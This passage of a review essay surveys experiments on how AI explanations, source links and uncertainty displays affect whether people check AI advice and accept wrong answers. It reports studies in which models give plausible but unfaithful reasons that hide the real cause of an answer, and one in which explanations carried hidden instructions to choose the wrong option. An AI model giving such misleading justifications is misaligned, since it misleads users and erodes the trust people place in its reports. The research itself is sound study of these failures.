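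These experiments support the parts of the model that concern c and L but provide little evidence about q, because the researchers deliberately kept trust steady. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", withheld its accuracy and gave no feedback during the main task. They also measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether they traced the path, so we can only infer how much people checked.

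Their account of the earlier failures is plausible. They suggest that in one study, one task was too easy for explanations to help, and a harder task came with explanations that were too complicated. But unless someone measures the effort beforehand, a defender of the theory can explain almost any null result in one of these two ways.

### What an explanation lets people verify

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They judge decisions by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five results where it did showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where it didn't, 21 showed no complementary performance.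 The other three did, but people performed just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

The close match calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available, and there were only five successes. Their reasoning does not depend on the number of successes, though, and four examples show how far it applies.

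A maze is the ideal case because finding a path can take an exhaustive search, but checking one takes only as long as following it. Computer scientists call a solution like this a certificate, because it lets someone confirm the answer quickly. Even in a maze, a proposed path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the exit is unreachable, since another path to it may exist.

A small change to the question can also make the certificate useless. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them shows only that it is reachable. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, the woman can use two fee schedules to verify that fund B is cheaper than fund A, but she could not use them to verify that fund B is the best fund available, because they contain no information about the other funds.

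An arithmetic step is nearly as easy to verify as a maze path. If the system tells her that moving £50,000 from a 0.9% fund to a 0.2% fund saves £350 in the first year, she can multiply £50,000 by 0.7%. As with the population figures for Brazil, this confirms the calculation but not the numbers that went into it. People also miss errors they are able to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in language models' solutions to mathematical problems. As with the mazes, the layout of the reasoning affected how well people could use it. They detected 73.5% of errors when the reasoning was shown as ordinary text and 85.6% when it was shown as an interactive graph.

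A legal citation is harder to check than Fok and Weld's nearest example, a factual question with an answer from a trusted source. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights a sentence that names Ulm, that sentence settles the question. Suppose instead that a chatbot tells a tenant she can recover her deposit and cites a court case. The citation lowers c, because she knows what to search for and can soon find out whether the case exists. But she may not be able to tell whether the judgment supports the advice or whether a later court overruled it. Her d is therefore high if the chatbot invented the case, but close to zero if the case is real and the chatbot misread it.

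No explanation can let a person verify a forecast when it is made. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records. The AI predicts that neither will default, but one does. On the day of the decision, a loan officer could have checked the applicants' incomes, but not whether they would later default. Fok and Weld therefore argue that researchers should judge reliance on forecasts by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, instead of by how each case turned out.

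An explanation can sometimes give people something easier to check than a forecast. Because fund A and fund B track the same index, the woman can compare their fees without knowing what the market will do. If the funds held different shares, she could check every fee and still not know which fund would grow faster.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) turns Fok and Weld's idea into a formal measure of how much a language model's written justification helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. It concludes that justifications score better only when they bring in external information suited to the subject. This fits the examples, where the fee schedule and the judgment are useful because they do not depend on the model.

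### Two kinds of difficulty

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most when a task is hard, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer and, for about half the participants, highlighted the words that had most influenced its prediction.

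To measure difficulty, the researchers looked at how far people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular of the five answers, the difficulty of a biography is

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people choose the five answers equally often. If 60% choose the same profession, it is 0.5. Scores for the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from 0.1 to 0.66.

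People accepted more wrong suggestions as the decisions got harder, whether or not they saw highlighting. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighting accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who did not. This difference shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people who saw highlighting tended to accept more.

The two studies are compatible because their tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort, but it has one clear answer that anyone can reach with patience. A hard biography fits more than one profession, though it is no longer than an easy one. Suppose it describes a surgeon who teaches at a medical school. Highlighting "teaches" and "university" shows why the AI chose "professor", but a reader who cannot decide between "surgeon" and "professor" has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. In the model's terms, a highlighted path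 can lower the high c of a large maze, but the d of an ambiguous biography stays low even when words are highlighted.

Zhang's result is less certain than the contrast makes it look. The effect of highlighting varied significantly with difficulty for agreement with wrong suggestions (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy on the same biographies (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlighting agreed with the AI's errors more often than people who had no AI. The finding also comes from a single task. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure reliance, so there are few other results to compare it with.

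Many real questions are probably hard in both ways. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem, compared with 59.1% for a complex one. These are self-assessments, but they may matter more than actual ability when someone decides whether to check.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, explanations from a language model let people judge answers faster than they could with only the source document, with no loss of accuracy. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, including synthesised answers that were harder to validate. The researchers suggest that people may have accepted answers to avoid the effort of checking them. Retrieved passages from the document also saved time, but they made people less likely to accept the answers.

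### Whether people weigh the costs at all

The main objection to the cost-benefit account is that people do not weigh costs this way, and that many never consider checking, so it makes no difference to them whether a check costs £80 or £30. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which they regard as more than a way of saving effort.

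Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh effort against reward largely subconsciously, and that this weighing becomes visible when many people respond to a change in either. Their fifth experiment supports this less than it seems to, because it showed people two options with prices side by side. This is evidence that people can put a value on an explanation when asked, but not that they do so unprompted.

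Payment is a better test, because a person who never considers checking should not respond to it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, using questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people who could consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions and declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 5.27 questions and 2% for the others. People with the same money at stake but no AI declined 41% of the time. The stakes made people more careful, but most of the AI's effect remained. The researchers did not record whether anyone verified the answers elsewhere.

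Ten cents may not be worth much effort. A study by Shaw and Nave partly addresses this possibility. They gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes secretly set to give wrong answers. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

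Even so, the paid group followed most of the wrong answers. Their accuracy was 64.2% when no chatbot was available, so the reward was enough to make them think. It was 45.5% when they had a chatbot that gave the wrong answer. The model can explain some of this gap, because a person who already has a probable answer gains less by working out another. But the feedback repeatedly showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, which should have raised q. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their study can't show how much each contributed.

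The time people spend on explanations fits both views. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether students would drop out of university, then see an AI's prediction and decide again. Some of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Among participants who were shown an explanation with this instruction and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

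In every one of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Checking less after an agreement can be sensible. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of cases where they agreed and 41% where they disagreed. The model therefore implies less checking after an agreement, but a habit of relaxing whenever a machine agrees would produce the same timings.

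Some researchers conclude that people need to be pushed to think about an AI's explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that forced people to do so, for instance by having them make their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation alone did. On average, they most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that such designs work by making it take more effort to accept the advice without thinking. We can't tell from the experiment which interpretation is right, because forcing people to engage both interrupts a habit and changes the effort involved.

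Whether people check advice may also depend on whether their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who had a weak AI and hard tasks, and who could be influenced by whether others verified the AI's answers. Making verification easier did not reduce the losses from poor decisions, but making it highly visible led nearly all users to verify. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and have yet to be tested in real workplaces.

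The most direct evidence on q comes from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which recorded people's checking directly. With one display of a language model's uncertainty, people made an average of 0.339 web searches when the answer was wrong and 0.157 when it was right. As the model of checking predicts, people checked more when they had a reason to doubt. Without a display of uncertainty, how much they checked did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so nothing in the wrong answers themselves seems to have prompted them to check.

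## Whether people inspect the evidence less once they have an explanation

People open somewhat less of the evidence when advice comes with a written explanation. The effect was clear in an experiment that put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. It was small and uncertain in one that put the evidence behind web links, which most people ignored anyway. Failure to open the evidence doesn't seem to be the main reason people accepted wrong advice in either experiment.

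### Documents on the same screen

Warren and colleagues showed 208 online participants a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants saw a verdict of "true" or "false" with a percentage for the model's certainty, and could open the two documents the model had used. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

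One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the model's certainty, for example that a document contradicted the claim. Both explanations quoted or summarised passages from the documents.

Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those given an explanation of the certainty. Both differences from the group with no explanation were statistically significant.

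This is a strict measure, because someone who skipped one of the 16 documents counts the same as someone who opened none. The explanations led people to leave some documents unread, but only three of the 208 participants opened none, and almost everyone opened at least one document for each claim.

The difference did not show up in participants' answers about what they had based their decisions on. They named the documents 67.8% of the time with no explanation, 71.0% with an explanation of the verdict, and 64.8% with an explanation of the certainty. Someone who has read only one of two documents can still truthfully say that they used the evidence.

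### Efficient reading or lost scrutiny

The people who opened fewer documents did not make measurably worse decisions.

| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Accepted right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |

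The differences in acceptance were not significant, and the gap between right and wrong verdicts was about the same in all three groups. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation, alone or with one document, often gave people enough to make a judgement. If the explanation had already quoted the passage that mattered, opening the second document would have taken time and given them little new information. Some participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the model's logic or see that it had misread a document.

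There are three reasons to be cautious about calling this efficient. First, people given an explanation of the verdict accepted four percentage points more of the wrong verdicts, and a real increase of that size could easily have gone undetected because the experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Second, participants who were merely unsure could ask for more research, so declining a wrong verdict did not mean that they had found the error. Third, they also declined more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

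The third reason is that the study's conditions suited people who skipped documents. The researchers had edited the explanations for quality and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on selected or out-of-context passages could be very persuasive, and that readers might not notice the problem if the documents were longer. Suppose the woman with the retirement savings reads an explanation that correctly quotes fund B's 0.2% fee but leaves out the early withdrawal charge two lines below it. She will miss the charge unless she opens the schedule.

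People in this task are better described as reading efficiently, but only because the explanations gave them a usable account of the documents. Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, reprints the study without new data in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun distinguishes an explanation's utility (whether it helps people achieve their goals) from its plausibility and its faithfulness. The explanations in the experiment saved people some reading but did not detectably improve their decisions. Sun also warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model, a risk this experiment was not designed to measure.

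People who trusted the system more reported using its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). Trust may have led people to use the documents less, but participants rated their trust after the task, so what some of them read in the documents may instead have lowered their trust.

### Links and follow-up questions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately and together. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as the one about Brazil's share of South America's population. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly. For each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Across the eight questions, everyone saw each combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three source links.

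Participants could click on the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. They could also write a follow-up question for Theta, although they would not see a reply.

| | Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
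| Wrote a follow-up question | Right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wrote a follow-up question | Wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Clicked a source | Right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Clicked a source | Wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

Explanations had their largest effect on whether people wanted to ask anything further. When Theta gave no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who wrote a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2% if the answer was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% if it was wrong. People given an explanation were about as satisfied with a wrong answer as with a right one.

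Some of this drop is harmless, because the obvious response to a bare "yes" is to ask why, and an explanation already covers that. But a follow-up question is a sign of doubt, and doubt often leads people to check. People with sources but no explanation were more likely to question Theta when it was wrong (47.1%) than when it was right (34.4%). People with neither were slightly less likely to question it when it was wrong than when it was right.

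Explanations had much less effect on whether people clicked on a source. With explanations, the share who did fell from 28.2% to 25.0% when Theta was right and from 27.9% to 22.1% when it was wrong, but the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

Most participants never clicked on a source, so an explanation could not make them click less. Forty-five people clicked on at least one source every time they had the chance, accounting for 180 of the 318 occasions on which anyone clicked. Whether someone clicked seems to have depended more on the person than on whether Theta gave an explanation.

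The results are compatible with those of Warren and colleagues. When Theta was wrong, an explanation reduced clicking by about a fifth. In the fact-checking task, explanations reduced the share of people who opened everything by about a third. The fall in clicking looks small in percentage points mainly because few people clicked even without an explanation.

### How much of the harm comes from fewer clicks

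People agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when it added sources, but adding an explanation as well reversed most of that drop. Agreement was 78.2% when Theta gave only the answer, 68.2% when it added sources, and 76.9% when it gave both sources and an explanation.

The drop in clicking can't explain all of this 8.7-point rise. Clicking fell by only 5.8 points, so even if every missing click would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, 2.9 points of the rise would remain unexplained.

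In practice, a click helped much less than that. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were only 12.8 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't. At that rate, the missing clicks would account for less than one of the 8.7 points. This difference is only a rough guide to what a click achieves, but most of the effect must have come from explanations changing what people believed, whether or not they opened a source.

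Sources also seem to have helped some people who did not open them. When Theta was wrong, people who had links but didn't click them answered correctly 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for answers without sources. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower and more careful thinking. People spent 1.39 minutes on wrong answers that came with sources, compared with 0.89 minutes on a bare answer, although they spent some of that time reading the sources.

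Warren and colleagues propose instead that sources may have helped in that experiment because the linked sites were credible. That could explain why sources made people more willing to accept right answers, but not why they made people less willing to accept wrong ones, since a respectable web address should make a wrong answer more convincing too.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One was the explanation about Brazil. According to another, skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then named echidnas as another.

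Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. But they did not click on sources significantly more often or spend significantly more time when the explanations were inconsistent. Those who rejected these answers had probably noticed the contradiction while reading and seen no need to open the sources. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because its responses were contradictory.

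The finding rests on only three questions. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in text that ChatGPT had written, rather than planting them, so the three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways. Someone who already knew about echidnas, for example, could have rejected that answer without help from the explanation. The effect was also limited, since people still accepted an answer about seven times in ten when the text in front of them contained the facts that disproved it.

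### References that lead nowhere

A much larger experiment appears to show that explanations reduce clicking. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to six groups and showed them AI-generated answers from Google to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People who received an explanation made 0.44 fewer clicks per answer than people who saw the plain AI answers. They also spent 1.3 seconds less on each answer, but that difference was not significant.

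This "explanation" was a standard text about how AI search works, adapted from Google's description of the strengths and weaknesses of AI search. People read it once, before they saw any answers, and it gave no reasons for believing any particular answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a general introduction to AI search changes how people treat its results, not whether reasons for an answer make people check that answer less.

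The clicks also can't show that these people opened fewer sources, because they had no links to open. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, and people averaged more than eight per page, most of which they needed to answer its six rating questions. Three other groups without links also made between 0.41 and 0.57 fewer clicks than the group with plain AI answers, including one that saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Since such different treatments had nearly the same effect, the group with plain AI answers may have clicked unusually often.

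The introduction made almost no difference to trust on average. But it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI, even though it listed misinterpretation, factual errors and bias among the system's limitations.

People whose AI answers included reference links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people with plain AI answers, spent 5.9 seconds longer on each answer, and trusted the answers slightly more. To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link with a bad one in three of each person's seven answers, chosen at random. The bad link was broken for five of the seven queries and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. The replacements had no measurable effect on trust, clicks or time.

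Li and Aral correctly conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. But people could discover the problem only by opening the one bad link in an answer, so we would expect the same result if few of them opened it. The result therefore does not show that people saw bad evidence and accepted it.

The group with references spent longer than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference then shrank, so some people may have started out more careful. This looks like the decline in checking that researchers expected in control rooms. But the early effort did not expose the bad links. People whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than people whose first answer had only good links trusted theirs.

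### Faster decisions

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a version of the game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations reduced the time people took and often made their decisions more accurate, but they did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

These results are compatible, because if most of the advice is right, accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Faster decisions don't prove that people checked less either, since following a clear explanation step by step is also quicker than solving a problem from the beginning.

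In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations had no significant effect on how long participants took, which is surprising because participants had more to read. The explanation for the right answer about Brazil is about 80 words long and takes about 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. But without sources, an explanation added only about two seconds on average when Theta was right and ten when it was wrong. Participants must have skimmed the explanations, spent less time thinking about the question for themselves, or both.

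### Why people open documents but not links

In the fact-checking task, almost everyone opened at least one document for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 45 of the 308 participants (15%) clicked at least one link for every answer that had links. The difference is even larger outside the laboratory.

In browsing records Pew Research Center collected in March 2025, people clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary, although 88% of the 12,593 summaries cited three or more sources. The true click rate could be a little higher, because the analysis covered only the first three links in each summary.

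People who saw a summary also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without a summary. They were more likely to end their browsing session there (26% compared with 16%). Summaries may have caused some of this, but Google showed them more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", and a sentence or two can answer many such questions.

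Effort probably explains part of the difference between documents and links. Participants in the fact-checking task could reveal a document with one click and read it beside the claim. A person who follows a link has to leave the page, find the relevant passage and come back. This fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people check more when checking takes less effort.

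But effort cannot be the whole reason, because Kim and colleagues found very different click rates with external links alone. In their preliminary study, participants who thought aloud on a video call with a researcher while using ChatGPT clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. They may have been more diligent because someone was watching. They also often had to ask ChatGPT for sources, and people who have just asked for a source are more likely to want to read it.

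How much people inspect the evidence also depends on their task. Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. In trial sessions, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead, and added the five-minute limit, to draw attention back to the AI. Judging whether the AI was right was still the participants' main job, whereas someone using a search engine usually wants the answer for some other purpose and has to interrupt that work to check it.

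Warren and colleagues also suggest that fact-checking may have felt more important than answering trivia questions. That may be true, but a task's importance does not reliably make people click on links. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, people answering health questions clicked on only about 7% of links.

The fact-checking system also displayed its certainty, which gave people an unusual reason to doubt it. Its certainty was below 50% for half the claims and 31% for the windmill claim. Theta gave no such warning. People who saw a verdict with 31% certainty and no explanation had little else to judge it by, so it is not surprising that most of them read the documents.

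Finally, people can be satisfied with a link without opening it. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and many participants complained that they could learn nothing about a document until they opened it. With a link, people can see the web address from the start. Several of Kim's participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The students Ouyang and Narechania observed rarely inspected references but were mostly satisfied with the answers. They often agreed with an answer without looking at a reference, even when the chatbot's references were less accurate.

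None of these researchers gave people the same documents both on the screen and behind links, so we do not know how much of the difference is due to where the evidence was. There is some evidence that showing people the basis for a claim helps them judge it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers added citations to a chatbot's claims about a dataset. Each citation showed the steps and results of the analysis behind the claim. People with these citations rated right claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, than people with no explanation did. When a claim was wrong, the citations also worked better than showing people the computer code. However, these ratings measure how well people told right claims from wrong ones, not how many people examined the analysis first.

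## Why a fluent explanation can win acceptance for wrong advice

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers mainly by changing what they believed. Whether such a change is reasonable depends on how often right and wrong advice come with equally good explanations.

### When a convincing explanation is evidence

A convincing explanation is evidence that advice is right only if right advice comes with one more often than wrong advice does. Suppose an automated adviser is right in 80 of 100 recommendations, and gives convincing explanations for 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones.

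| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation | 72 | 17 | 19% |
| Unconvincing explanation | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 20% |

A user should put the chance that the advice is wrong at 20% before reading the explanation and at 19% (17 in 89) after reading a convincing one, so she has learned almost nothing about whether the advice is correct.

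Now suppose she wrongly assumes that only 30% of wrong recommendations come with convincing explanations. She would then expect six convincing wrong recommendations alongside the 72 right ones, and correctly infer from this that the chance of an error has fallen to 6 in 78, or about 8%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

odds of error afterwards = odds of error before × (W ÷ R)

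where W is the share of wrong advice that comes with a convincing explanation and R is the share of right advice that does. In the example the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The true ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.90, which barely changes them. The user's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, which cuts them to a third. If W and R are equal, the explanation is no evidence at all, however persuasive it is.

This error can lead the woman with the retirement savings to skip a check worth making. She thought there was a 10% chance that moving to fund B was a mistake, so a check that cost £80 was worth £120 to her. With the true rates, a convincing explanation lowers the 10% to 9.5%, and the check is still worth £114. With the rates she assumes, it lowers the 10% to 3.6%, so the check seems to be worth only £43 and she skips it.

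An unconvincing explanation is a somewhat better guide, because 27% of the recommendations that come with one are wrong. But only 11 recommendations do, and a user who rejected them all would avoid three of the 20 errors and lose eight good recommendations.

The assumption that wrong advice is hard to justify probably comes from dealing with people. A colleague who has the wrong answer often hesitates or gets stuck when asked why. A language model, however, can write fluent reasons for a right or wrong answer.

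People can tailor an explanation to what convinces their audience. In an experiment reported in *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024), one person proposed an explanation of objective information to another. Explanations that fitted the facts better were more persuasive, and the people proposing them expected this and tailored them to the facts. If someone chooses an explanation for its fit, a good fit is weak evidence that the explanation is true. A language model that produces an answer and then reasons to match it creates the same problem without any intention to persuade.

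W and R also depend on the reader, because an argument that convinces a layperson may not convince a specialist. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch an AI's errors in diagnosing skin disease.

Researchers can estimate how much usable information an explanation adds before they test it on people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies such a method to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts. The explanations, which included heat maps and examples, contained substantial information of their own, and all three kinds improved people's decisions. In the other, people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Nearly all the explanations added almost nothing that people could not already see, and they did not help, as the method would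 have predicted.

### What makes an explanation convincing

Many researchers suspect that people accept explanations partly because they are easy to read, but one prominent result supporting this is weaker than it first looked. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of the chance that its answer was right. The first version of the paper called this a "persuasion paradox".

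In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision that dropped the word "persuasion". The two figures are unchanged, but the differences between the four kinds of support people received were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). According to the new abstract, no single kind is effective everywhere. Even a clear difference would not have shown that ease of reading was the cause, since an explanation and a percentage differ in many other ways.

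Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People were treating length as evidence of accuracy when wrong answers were about as likely as right ones to come with a long explanation.

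Reasons may also keep influencing people who have learned that they are worthless. The investment blog TEBI describes online experiments in which people rated hypothetical companies from 0 to 100, starting from a neutral 50. They saw an analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short supporting story, and then learned for certain whether it was relevant to the company. Those who learned that it was irrelevant should have returned to 50, but a false story still moved their beliefs about three times as far as a false number did. If the same holds for automated advice, a person who checks an explanation and finds it wrong may still lean towards the advice.

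An explanation can also make people feel they understand how a system reached its answer when they do not. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

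One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, and a fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards. Yet participants rated the one-sided explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, finding them helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces. Palod and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers tune language models to produce responses that satisfy users.

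We can roughly estimate W and R from these ratings if we treat "helpful" as a stand-in for "convincing". The paper reports how often people accepted answers and how often they judged them correctly, with separate figures for explanations they found helpful and those they didn't. These figures imply that people found the one-sided explanation helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, which are closer than the 90% and 85% in the invented example. People accepted 69% of the answers whose explanation they found helpful, but only about 51% of those answers were right.

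The reasoning traces were slightly better evidence of whether an answer was right, since people found them helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. But when a trace seemed helpful, people accepted the answer 87% of the time, although it was right only about 55% of the time.

Unfaithful explanations can bring W and R closer together. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed how in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on the next question, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. A faithful explanation would have been that the earlier answers were all A, which any reader would have rejected as a reason.

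People may not be able to tell unfaithful explanations from faithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted it equally whether its explanation was faithful or unfaithful. More faithful explanations would help people catch errors like the one Turpin's group induced, where the real cause is obviously bad. They would help less when a model makes a subtle slip in a long calculation and reports the calculation accurately, because a reader can follow every step and still miss the slip.

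### Whether explanations persuade people regardless of correctness

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, but their figures only partly support this.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
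| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. If the explanations had persuaded people regardless of correctness, the two increases should have been about equal. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was wider with every kind of explanation than with none.

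In the researchers' table, people who read either the arguments for and against or a summary of the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The researchers, however, say that only the arguments for and against produced both improvements. The reasoning traces produced as wide a gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as the arguments for and against did.

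However, the experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could easily shift it by several points. One-sided explanations may have had no effect on the acceptance of wrong answers, or may have raised it by 15 points. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided explanations could also be due to chance.

There is still good reason to expect two-sided explanations to help, because the best case against a right answer should usually be weaker than the best case for it, and a reader who has both can compare them. But this only works if the reader can judge the arguments, and a fluent case against a right answer could mislead people too. Participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 61.5% of the time with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with none. Those who said they could not solve the problem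 did better with two-sided explanations (56.7%) than with none (46.7%). These subgroups are even smaller, so they provide only weak evidence of a reversal.

A larger experiment offers stronger evidence that explanations do not always increase the acceptance of wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to decide whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. An AI gave advice based on the photographs and the technical specifications. Its advice was right 75% of the time, judged against the verdicts of three car experts. Half the participants also read explanations of the advice.

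Explanations made people more likely to follow right advice, which they did 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without (p = .007). People overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7% compared with 40.0%), but this difference was well within chance (p = .515).

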